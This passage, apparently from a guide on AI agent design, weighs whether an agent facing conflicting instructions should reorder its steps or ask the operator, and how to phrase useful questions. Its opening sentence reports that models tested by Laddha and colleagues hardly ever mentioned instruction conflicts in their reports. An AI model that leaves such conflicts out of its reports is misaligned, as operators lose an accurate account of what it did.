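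The policy also depends on the agent writing the report, and the models that Laddha and colleagues tested hardly ever mentioned a conflict between instructions. An operator who allows reordering should have the software record the order of the actions, so that the report doesn't depend on the model.

#### The case for asking

Asking the operator leaves the decision with the person who has the authority to make it and who may know about a policy that isn't recorded in the system. Asking is therefore the natural choice when the agent is in real doubt about an irreversible step. For small reversible steps it wastes time, and an operator who is asked about every step may start approving them without reading the questions.

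The person may also not know the answer. In TiGanEval, the agent could question the simulated user, who answered from their own incomplete understanding. If the agent asked the shop owner, "Shall I add the retry module?", the owner would say yes. A better question includes the evidence, so the owner can answer without already knowing about the lost responses: "The records show that most timed-out payments went through. Should I check for an earlier charge before trying again?"

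An agent also doesn't have to stop all work when it asks a question. If it has a dependency graph, it can see which steps don't depend on the answer and continue with those. In the migration, it could check the records while it waits, and leave the old machine running if no reply comes.
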